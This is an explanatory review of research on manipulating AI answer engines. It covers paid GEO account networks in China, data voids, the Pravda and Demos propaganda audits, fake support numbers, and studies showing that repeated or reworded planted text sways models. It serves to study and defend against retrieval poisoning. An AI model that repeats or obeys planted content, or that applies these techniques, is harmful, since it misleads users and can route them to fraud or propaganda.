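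The researchers could not run the full test on commercial products. OpenAI and Google carry out their agents' searches on their own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results, and the researchers considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on the live web. They could only count how often each product cited user-generated pages. These pages received 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's product. OpenAI's agent may still read such pages without citing them, but the difference is a reason not to assume that all commercial systems are equally exposed.

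404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Reddit community about self-experimentation that banned discussion of peptides because promotional posts had overwhelmed it. Reddit replied that it has spent twenty years detecting fake accounts and will ask suspicious automated ones to prove that a human is behind them. That may catch bots, but it does little about a single sentence praising a restaurant, which, as Zhang told 404 Media, a sincere customer could have written.

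### A commercial network

These experiments show that planted posts can get through, but not how much paid planting occurs. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one commercial operation in China from the accounts that publish its articles to the answers that cite them.

The researchers began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, which gave them two accounts known to publish paid material. A promotional article has to name the client, so they collected the names of other clients these accounts promoted, searched for more accounts that wrote about the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it met at least one of three criteria: it promoted several clients, it shared near-identical titles with another account, or it wrote about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

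The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. Almost all of these classifications are inferences, because the researchers had proof of payment only for their own two orders. A person who checked 153 of the article labels agreed with 89%. The evidence about accounts is weaker, because the validation sample included only seven ordinary accounts and the method wrongly included five of them in the network. The network may therefore contain some honest publishers. It is also probably missing many real members, since the search could find only accounts that used a known client's name in a title.

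The articles mostly promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food, exam courses and liver supplements. Very few people followed the accounts. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers, although many had names that sounded like news outlets. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms regularly published articles with the same title, typically about half an hour apart. Publishing this much for so few followers makes sense if the articles are meant for search engines and answer engines.

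In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine answer engines questions that the network's articles seemed designed to answer, such as which road-bike brands are best. They could still open 1,580 of the cited pages, and they tried to trace these back to the network. Because articles get copied to other sites, they used three definitions of a network page.

| Level | What counts | All nine engines | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
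|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A known network account published the page | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | The above, plus pages whose title matches a network article for the same client or whose byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | The above, plus any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The strict figure is probably too low, because it misses copies on other sites and accounts that the team never found. The broad figure is too high, because it includes a genuine review of the client's product by an independent journalist. Whether ChatGPT cited any planted pages depends on the definition, because none of its cited pages could be traced to the network and the 16% consists entirely of pages that mention a client and might be honest. The team used an older ChatGPT model through a developer interface, so the current consumer product could behave differently.

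All of these percentages come from questions that the network was targeting, so they don't measure what share of citations in ordinary use is planted.

The researchers also measured how often the engines named the network's clients. They chose 14 clients with long campaigns, asked one question about each client's product category, and compared the client with a leading brand in that category. Across 334 answers from eight engines, the clients appeared in 52% and the leaders in 68%. The clients' rate is high for fairly obscure brands. The campaigns may have contributed, but these figures alone don't show that they did.

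But nobody knows how often the engines would have named these brands without the campaigns. A company that can pay for months of promotion may also have shops, customers and real reviews. The engines named a client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the others. Planted pages would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary popularity, because popular brands appear more often in both web pages and answers. Clients with more articles did not appear more often, either among these 14 or in a separate check of 40 others, though one might expect them to if the articles were the main cause. To measure a campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare answers before and after it, or assign campaigns to products at random. Liu and colleagues could draw firmer conclusions because their topics did not exist until they posted about them.

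The bicycle campaign is the clearest example of a claim from the network appearing in answers. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming one manufacturer, and many of them described a supposedly traditional ranking of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three attempts when asked to rank road bikes. More than half of the references behind those answers had the brand or the phrase in their titles. Gemini also repeated the ranking, but Google's AI Overviews called an established rival the king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

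The engines also resisted the network when a public authority had documented the facts. A regulator had penalised one of the network's clients, a firm selling stock tips. When asked whether the firm was reliable, the engines mentioned the penalty in 19 of 25 answers, including some that cited the network's articles defending the firm.

### Fraud

Some people plant content to steal from users directly. Tang and colleagues found 335 accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake customer service numbers for repairs and returns. They judged these to be a separate operation and left them out of the study. Liu and colleagues mention earlier research on malicious web addresses that appear among the sources of AI search engines. These addresses might lead to phishing pages, which imitate real companies to collect passwords.

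Neither team measured how often these frauds succeed. A fake phone number is especially dangerous in an answer engine because the user can call it without opening the page. Someone who asks how to cancel a subscription may reach a fraudster this way. In the Cornell Tech experiments, the agents returned to the same user-generated pages most often when asked about cancelling services.

### China's broadcast and what followed

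Commercial planting became a national issue in China on March 15, 2026, when state television's annual consumer-rights programme demonstrated a GEO service. According to Tang and colleagues, the service got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The state-run channel CGTN reports that one vendor claimed it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place a product in the top three on virtually any AI platform. Some vendors also offered to spread false information about a client's competitors. These are sales claims, and the uneven results in the network study suggest that vendors can't influence AI answers so reliably.

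Chinese law already required advertising to be recognisable as advertising. On April 30, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. A bulletin on September 2 named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. China also now has voluntary industry standards for how vendors measure visibility, write contracts, set prices and avoid manipulation, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026).

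The publicity changed how vendors described their services more than it changed the amount of business. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation published in June, found that the business had continued and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Vendors that had offered to influence a model's answers now spoke of "source management" and of helping models understand a brand accurately.

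The network that Tang and colleagues tracked adapted in a similar way. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall. But ranked lists, which the broadcast had used as its example, dropped from half of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, replaced by articles built around buyers' questions and other formats. The bicycle maker's campaign kept its rankings until early September and then dropped most of them within days, about when the regulator's bulletin appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the bulletin was the reason, but a campaign that can change format this quickly is a problem for any filter that looks for a particular kind of article.

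### Where honest optimization ends

The hospital and the supplement seller may use much the same methods. Wen and colleagues argue that honest and malicious practitioners both want visibility in the answer but differ in the limits they accept. Honest ones keep their claims true and easy to check, while malicious ones invent statistics or endorsements. A clear title, a relevant figure and a post on a popular site can help either one, so an engine that penalised these methods would hurt the hospital too. Chen and Koudas's findings fit this view. The page feature that most reliably went with citations was a close match to what people ask, which good writers aim for anyway.

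The argument is convincing for a single page but weaker for a campaign. A company that spreads its praise over 188 accounts is hiding that it all comes from one source, which an honest company has little need to do. An engine can't observe intent, but it can detect shared titles and coordinated timing. These signs don't show who is to blame, because a client may not know how its agency distributes the articles.

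Planted articles can be true, so truth is not a sufficient test either. Chinese advertising rules avoid this problem by using disclosure as the test. Tang and colleagues interpret them to mean that an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even if it is entirely accurate.

Wen and colleagues want answer engines to add their own disclosure label when a cited page carries a clear commercial signal, such as a sponsorship tag. That would help with companies that declare their advertising, but the covert networks leave the tags out. The labels would therefore fall mainly on the more honest advertisers and might even make covert promotion more attractive.

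Competition gives sellers another reason to manipulate answer engines. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) set up rival product pages and asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among them. Each seller gained by manipulating the engine whatever its rivals did, but when several did it, they all got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Most of those pages used hidden instructions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to planted content, but the incentive probably does. A business that decides to do the same and asks an answer engine for help may not get neutral advice. When Tang and colleagues asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network had been promoting.

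## Why do planted pages work best where little else has been written?

When Liu and colleagues planted posts on a subject they had made up, most of the engines they tested cited the posts. Such a subject is an extreme case of a data void, a term coined in 2018 by Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to searches where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic", and contrasts "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving". A search engine can choose among many pages about basketball, but has to use whatever it finds about underwater basket weaving.

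A planted page about melatonin has to compete with pages from hospitals and health agencies to be retrieved. If it is retrieved, the model will probably also read a page that contradicts it, and the model already learned a good deal about melatonin in training. A page about Ulvexa, the invented supplement, faces none of these obstacles.

BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* recounts how Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, got chatbots to present him as the champion hot-dog eater among journalists. Presumably no one else had ranked journalists this way, so the engines had no rival list to find, and nobody had a reason to publish a denial.

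Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free". Even if that is right, the remaining 1% may be concentrated in odd questions like this one, and there are many of them. BGR cites a Google statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before.

### Five kinds of data void

The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's report describes five kinds of data void. The examples below come from that report, as Guerra and colleagues summarise them.

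| Kind | How the gap arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search before reporters have established the facts | After the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, searches found false claims that left-wing groups were responsible |
| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase, publishes pages that use it and encourages people to look it up | Conspiracy theorists spread the phrase "crisis actors" after mass shootings |
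| Outdated terms | Writers stop using a term before searchers do | Activists and institutions wrote less about "social justice", and people who mock "social justice warriors" wrote more |
| Fragmented concepts | Different names for one subject lead to separate sets of pages | In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different results |
| Problematic queries | Reliable authors rarely address a question in the form people ask it | "Did the Holocaust happen?" returned pages by Holocaust deniers |

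Reporters usually fill a breaking-news void within days, but the other kinds can last for years. A planter can also create a void by inventing a term. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, the two researchers recall people who did this without promoting any single website. These people were building "an ecology around the terms", so that a search for one would return a whole set of pages using it.

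### An experiment with 56 invented claims

In October 2026, Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi published the first controlled experiment on data voids and answer engines. They invented 90 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering all five kinds of void. They discarded any that might cause harm or that already had content online, which left 56. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always painted red. In another, they renamed two-factor authentication "dual-proof login".

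The team wrote one web page for each claim, with ChatGPT's help, and put the pages on three kinds of sites. Before publishing anything, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and related the other six to existing concepts.

Twenty-five days after publication, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim, using a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always with a citation. The table shows the share for each kind of site.

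| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old (20 pages) | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site that the team submitted to Google (21 pages) | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site that the team did not submit (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding the pages not submitted to Google, the overall rate rises to 42.3%. All the new sites used the same free hosting service, and the main difference between the two groups was that the team had asked Google to index only one group. Submitting a site takes minutes and is free. The established site did better still, though only with Gemini and Sonar Pro. It was older, had incoming links and was indexed automatically, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

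The odds of a claim appearing also varied with the kind of void. They were about 3.6 times the average for claims attached to recent events and about 0.3 times the average for conspiracy questions. The researchers suggest that engines favour fresh pages and answer more cautiously when a question sounds like a conspiracy theory, but they didn't test either explanation.

Writing the page to suit answer engines made no detectable difference. The team gave 46 pages five features that were associated with retrieval or citation in a separate analysis of ChatGPT's searches, such as statistics, technical terms and an early summary. The ten pages without these features did about as well. This makes sense if the features help a page beat its competitors, since these pages had hardly any competitors. But ten pages is a small group, and some claims were much easier to plant than others for reasons the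 team couldn't identify. The results rule out large effects of page features, such as a doubling of the odds, but not modest ones.

The user's tone had little effect on how often the planted page appeared. It appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. Again, the team could rule out only effects large enough to double or halve the odds, such as a drop from 31% to about 18%. With a sample of this size, they might not have been able to confirm a smaller effect, such as a sceptical tone lowering the rate to 23%. The same limit applies to the choice of engine.

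The user's tone had more influence on warnings. The warning rate, which counts any doubt or caveat, was 26.8% overall, 41% when the user sounded sceptical and 16% when the user asked neutrally, as most people presumably would. When asked neutrally, Gemini gave 18 answers that contained planted content, and only one of them included a warning. A parent who asks neutrally whether Ulvexa is safe would be among the least likely to be warned that little has been written about it.

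Users could also make things worse by using the planted page's words in their questions. When the researchers added more of its vocabulary to a neutral question, ChatGPT's rate rose from 29% to 39%, and the other two engines' rates rose by five to seven points. A planter who spreads a rumour on a parenting forum also exposes readers to that vocabulary, which they may then use when they ask about it.

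The experiment can't show how much worse data voids are than well-covered subjects, because it included none of the latter. The closest it came was a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails attached to the heavily reported Epstein case. That claim appeared in one of nine answers. The experiment also used only one page per claim, so its results probably understate what a campaign with many pages could do.

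### The dispute over Russian propaganda

The best-known test of planted content on a widely covered subject concerns the war in Ukraine. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites. It only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

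In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) attributed this to the network deliberately flooding the web with those claims. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

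Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern ran their own test that April and found far less. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) conclude that chatbots mostly cite Pravda sites when no better source covers the question.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
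| Questions | Full list not published | 13, all published: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five matching obscure Pravda stories |
| Form of the questions | Some took the false claim for granted | "Yes" or "no", with an explanation and a list of sources |
| Sample | Full data not published | 416 answers, from two countries |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33% | 5% |

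Much of the gap may come from how the questions are worded. A chatbot can reject a false claim more easily when someone asks whether it is true than when the question assumes it. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post critical of such audits, says NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that NewsGuard's prompts only required a chatbot to agree with the falsehood.

The counting rules are harder to compare. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That doesn't fit the breakdown in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, where 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. Without NewsGuard's coding rules, outsiders can't tell whether the accusation is correct.

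Timing may also matter. NewsGuard's report drew wide attention to its examples, so by the time the second team asked about them, a chatbot could find articles explaining that they were false. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. A data void can close once someone publicises it, and a later audit of the same claim then tests chatbots against a different set of pages.

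The strongest evidence for data voids comes from which questions led chatbots to link to the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues found such links in 34 answers, or 8%. Links appeared in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 answers to the obscure questions, but in none of the 96 answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. If the network had influenced the chatbots on all topics, some links should have appeared for the broad questions too.

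But a lack of other coverage can't be the whole explanation. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none, although all three faced the same gaps in coverage. The design of the product evidently mattered. Gemini still gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini's errors could have come from other websites, from training or from invention.

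Four of the 34 answers used the Pravda link to support the false claim. Most of the other 30 expressed some doubt, but about a third of the 30 presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which can give a planted claim undeserved credibility even when the engine doesn't endorse it. Only one said plainly that the site spreads disinformation.

The two explanations are also less opposed than the dispute suggests. The publisher floods the web, and data voids explain why that sometimes works. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network isn't targeting voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a publisher that does this will fill some voids without aiming at them. Sadeghi (2025) of NewsGuard later described propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information in *AI and Data Voids*.

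The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian documents that lay out a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war. The plan may or may not have succeeded, and propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their success, such as protecting their budgets.

It is also unclear how much of this material models have absorbed in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found a large number of Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. But researchers could not yet test what a large open model had memorised, because the training data of the model they needed ends in December 2023 and the network published most of the articles after that.

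A separate study by ISD, a research organisation that monitors disinformation, found that almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources. Those sources are a much broader category than Pravda, and the figure includes answers that cited a source without endorsing its claims. The chatbots cited these sources more often when questions were biased, or were about conscription in Ukraine or perceptions of NATO. Riddle, a publication about Russian affairs, says the results support the data-void explanation. Much has been written about NATO, though there may be little about a particular claim.

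### The Demos report

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a larger study of a different Russian operation. *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine, examines the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights charity. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. They wrote questions about the claims in English, French and German, put them to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and collected 3,000 answers.

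About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 16.6% served the operation's purpose by endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically or treating the foundation as a legitimate voice in a debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Adding the last two figures would overstate the damage, because leaving out a source's background is a much smaller failure than repeating its claim.

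Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, presents the results as proof that hostile states already manipulate what models retrieve. The study shows that models cite this material and sometimes endorse it, but its evidence for the cause is weaker. flyingpenguin objects that the researchers never separated what the models retrieved from what they remembered from training. The post also disputes the evidence that the foundation built its pages for machines. According to Miller, 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin applies this setting automatically, and that Demos's own page about the report has it too.

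The tested models may also differ from the products people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model tested was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral said its consumer product has safeguards that the raw model lacks.

A data void could explain the results as well as skilful manipulation could. Carl Miller said that such claims don't belong in "any sort of mainstream discourse". For that reason, few newspapers would think to publish an article denying that Ukraine sells human meat. But the researchers couldn't confirm this explanation, because all 50 claims came from the foundation's own articles and they had no widely covered claims for comparison.

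### What silence is worth

An engine that finds no page disputing a claim may treat that absence as evidence for the claim. How much the absence should count depends on how likely someone would have been to dispute the claim if it were false.

Suppose a page says that melatonin never causes side effects in children. Doctors study melatonin and parents often ask about it, so if the claim were false, a search would have perhaps a 95% chance of finding a contradiction. If it were true, the chance might be 10%, because some pages will be wrong. Finding no contradiction would then be 18 times as likely if the claim is true (90%) as if it is false (5%), a likelihood ratio that strongly supports the claim.

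Now suppose the page says the same about Ulvexa. No doctor has heard of it, so the chance of finding a contradiction might be 2% if the claim is false and 1% if it is true. The likelihood ratio for finding no contradiction is then 99/98, or about 1.01. As in the previous case, the search finds no dissent, but here that is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

These percentages are invented. An engine would have to estimate the real ones, and the number of independent publishers that have written about the subject is a useful clue. If dozens of unconnected organisations discuss melatonin, some of them were in a position to notice a false claim about it. Claims about Ulvexa have had no such check if every page on it comes from one seller.

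Having few sources can also be evidence against a claim. If every small aircraft at a major airshow had been red, aviation magazines and visitors would have mentioned it. An engine should doubt a claim found only on one unknown site more when many people would have seen the thing described than when the subject is private or dull. A village bakery's opening hours may appear only on the bakery's own page, and there is no reason to distrust them.

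An engine should therefore compare the count with what is expected for that kind of subject. Even then, the count can't distinguish a hoax from a new discovery or a minority view, which may also have few publishers at first. Guerra and colleagues think people may ultimately need to make this judgement. An engine can still tell the user that a claim rests on a single publisher without calling it false. Google already shows warning banners on some searches that hit data voids, though inconsistently. Alyukov and colleagues propose passing those warnings to chatbots that use the search results.

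Counting publishers is harder than counting websites. The Pravda network has about 150 web domains but takes its stories from a much smaller set of outlets. In the Demos study, the models cited the foundation's material through 437 links, which Miller describes as one source made to look like many. The accounts in China's commercial placement networks create the same impression. An engine that counted domains or links would treat these subjects as well covered and apply less scrutiny where it is most needed.

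## What do language models do when the pages they read disagree?

Most questions don't fall into a data void, and an answer engine usually finds several publishers who don't quite agree on the answer. How it should respond depends on why they disagree. If two pages give different totals because one is three years old, the engine should use the newer page, but always choosing the newer page would hide an honest disagreement between doctors.

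### Five kinds of disagreement

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts sets of search results into five types and defines an appropriate response to each. Its dataset contains 458 questions from existing collections, with about nine search results for each. Two annotators labelled every set independently, and a third reviewed the label.

| Type | Questions | Example | Appropriate response |
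|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Pages date the Titanic's departure to "April 1912" or to April 10, 1912 | Answer directly |
| Complementary answers | 115 | One airport is the biggest by area and another by passenger numbers | Combine the answers and explain how they fit together |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Pages disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the debate neutrally |
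| Outdated information | 62 | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, perhaps mentioning the older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | One page gives the wrong release date for a season of a TV series | Ignore the wrong page |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at identifying the type of disagreement, and it was right 65.3% of the time. When simply told to answer from the search results, the models responded appropriately to 59% to 68% of the questions. They did better on the facts, including the correct answer about 90% of the time when a question had only one.

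Models had the most trouble with questions on which sources gave conflicting opinions. The model with the best overall score, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering, responded appropriately to only 36.2% of these questions, compared with 74% to 83% for other types of question. It tended to present a single view, or several views while leaning strongly towards one.

When the researchers told the models which type of disagreement they faced, appropriate responses rose by about 24 points on average. A real answer engine doesn't have that label, but asking the models to identify the type before answering still gained 9 points, and it raised the 36.2% to 73.3%. The models could evidently write a balanced answer but often failed to recognise that the question needed one.

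The models in this test, which included GPT-4o, have since been superseded. The benchmark also has only five cases of misinformation, so it provides almost no evidence about planted content. The case in the table was probably an innocent mix-up, since the wrong release date was the day the season ended. The researchers think misinformation is rare among top search results, but their questions covered topics such as the Titanic, where few people would pay to influence the answers.

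*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) turns the five types of disagreement into a training method. The researchers trained four fairly small open models to assess each page, name the type, and then answer or refuse. On 736 new questions, the untrained models scored at most 0.43 and the trained models at least 0.83 on a measure of refusing when, and only when, the pages can't support an answer (1 is perfect). However, the training data labelled source quality by web address, so a planted Reddit post would get the same label as a pharmacist's post there.

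### Which source wins when nothing else differs

It is hard to tell from real web pages how much the publisher affects a model's answer. A model may favor a health agency's page because of its publisher or because the page answers the question more directly. An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* by Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), examined relevance and style. As summarized in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), the study found that the models mostly relied on the pages most relevant to the question, and that signs of credibility people look for, such as the source, had little effect.

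Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed those complications by inventing both the facts and the sources. They started with tables describing 373 fictional people, places, products and other subjects, then made copies with one detail changed, such as a person's nationality. This gave them 7,440 pairs of contradictory but equally plausible tables. The models couldn't know the answer from training, and nothing in the text favoured either version.

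The researchers then attributed the tables to four kinds of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts. They asked 13 open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, to choose between the two versions, A and B. Instead of counting answers, they read off the probability that the model assigned to each option:

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

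Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If that rises to 0.65 when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media account, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference the model already had for the content of version A. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

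All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations to smaller ones, and accounts with more followers to those with fewer. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

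This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study. A model may favor some sources when pages are equally relevant and still ignore the source when one page matches the question much better. An answer engine rarely has to choose between otherwise identical pages, so a preference measured on such pages may have little influence on its answers.

The models also seldom declined to choose, although they had no good basis for choosing. When neither table had a source, eight of the 13 models gave the option "Can't be answered" a probability below 10%. Naming the sources changed that probability only slightly for most models.

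Designers can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the models. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the reply significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar problem with individual pages. When asked which document had most influenced its answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right for only 26% of questions.

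### Majority or mere repetition?

A model that sides with two social media accounts over one government agency could be responding to the second account's agreement, which might be reasonable, or just to seeing the claim twice. Schuster and colleagues separated these explanations with three tests that each set a government agency against social media.

| What supported the social media version | Second account? | Text repeated? | Average change in preference |
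|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | Yes | Yes | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts, named together above one table | Yes | No | 6.2 points |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | No | Yes | 30.0 points |

All the models switched to the social media version in the first and third tests but stayed with the government's version in the second. Repeating the text without adding a second account therefore had almost as much effect as doing both, while adding only a second account had little effect. Repeating a table with no source was usually enough to make the models prefer it to a table with a source.

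To counter this, the researchers told the models to consider the credibility of the sources. The instruction included the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The models moved back towards their original preferences, but in most cases not far enough to restore the ranking.

Training worked better. The team made two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The first copy, the "teacher", stayed fixed and saw each table once. The second, the "student", saw some tables once and some twice, and training adjusted it to minimise this quantity:

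0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term penalises the student whenever repeating a table moves its answer away from the one the teacher gave without repetition. The smaller term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's.

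The researchers trained the student model on newspapers and individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. They also gave it a prompt to consider credibility. When repeated text without a source conflicted with a government agency, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the repeated text came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

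The method makes a model more consistent but doesn't improve its preferences, because the student inherits the teacher's ranking. It also teaches the model to give a second identical table no weight, which is right when the table is a copy but wrong when it comes from an independent source. The researchers tested the method on only one small model, with short tables and a forced choice between two answers, whereas real pages repeat one another in different words.

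### Rewording makes repetition more persuasive

Naphade tested the effect of repetition using paragraphs from real web pages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten paragraphs that contradicted its initial answer. The paragraphs came from different pages in one version of the experiment and were paraphrases of a single page in the other.

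The paraphrases changed more answers than the different pages did for all four models. For example, they changed 75.6% of a Gemini 2.5 model's answers, compared with 63.7% for the different pages. The different pages changed more answers when there were only one or two, but the paraphrases overtook them as more were added. Asking the models to reason step by step shifted their answers by less than half a percentage point on average.

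Part of this effect may arise because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, whereas the other paragraphs came straight from the web. Earlier research had found that models tend to favour text written by language models. Someone who uses a language model to reword planted posts would benefit whatever the cause.

Repetition had less influence when the model had already read one paragraph on each side. In that situation, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave more weight to different pages than to paraphrases, but some smaller models did not. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the paragraph supporting it came first.

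In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a simpler test with false claims about invented people. They gave four models either one news report of a claim or three reports of it from different invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The "note" was a statement to the model that all the reports came from one story.

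| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reworded reports | Copies, with note | Reworded reports, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently used the note. Without the note, three reworded reports convinced the model every time. That is reasonable if the wording differs because different reporters looked into the matter, but the wording of planted articles differs only because someone rewrote the text.

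Gemini 2.5 Pro still marked many repeated claims as true when it had the option to answer "unsure". After one report, it answered "unsure" for 89% of the claims. After three identical copies of the report, it marked 59% of the claims as true, and after three reworded reports, it marked all of them as true.

### Have newer models stopped counting copies?

The newest models treat repetition differently, at least when told where the reports came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 short scenarios in which observers made conflicting reports, for example about where an item was. The scenarios gave each observer's record, such as seven of eight or four of eight earlier reports correct, and stated whether two messengers were passing on the same observation or two separate ones.

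The researchers changed one feature at a time and measured how many percentage points each model's choices moved towards the side the change favoured. These are the results for five models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the observer with the better record | Swapping the two records | Repeating a report | Adding a messenger with the same observation | Replacing the shared observation with separate ones |
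|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | −7 | 8 | 20 |

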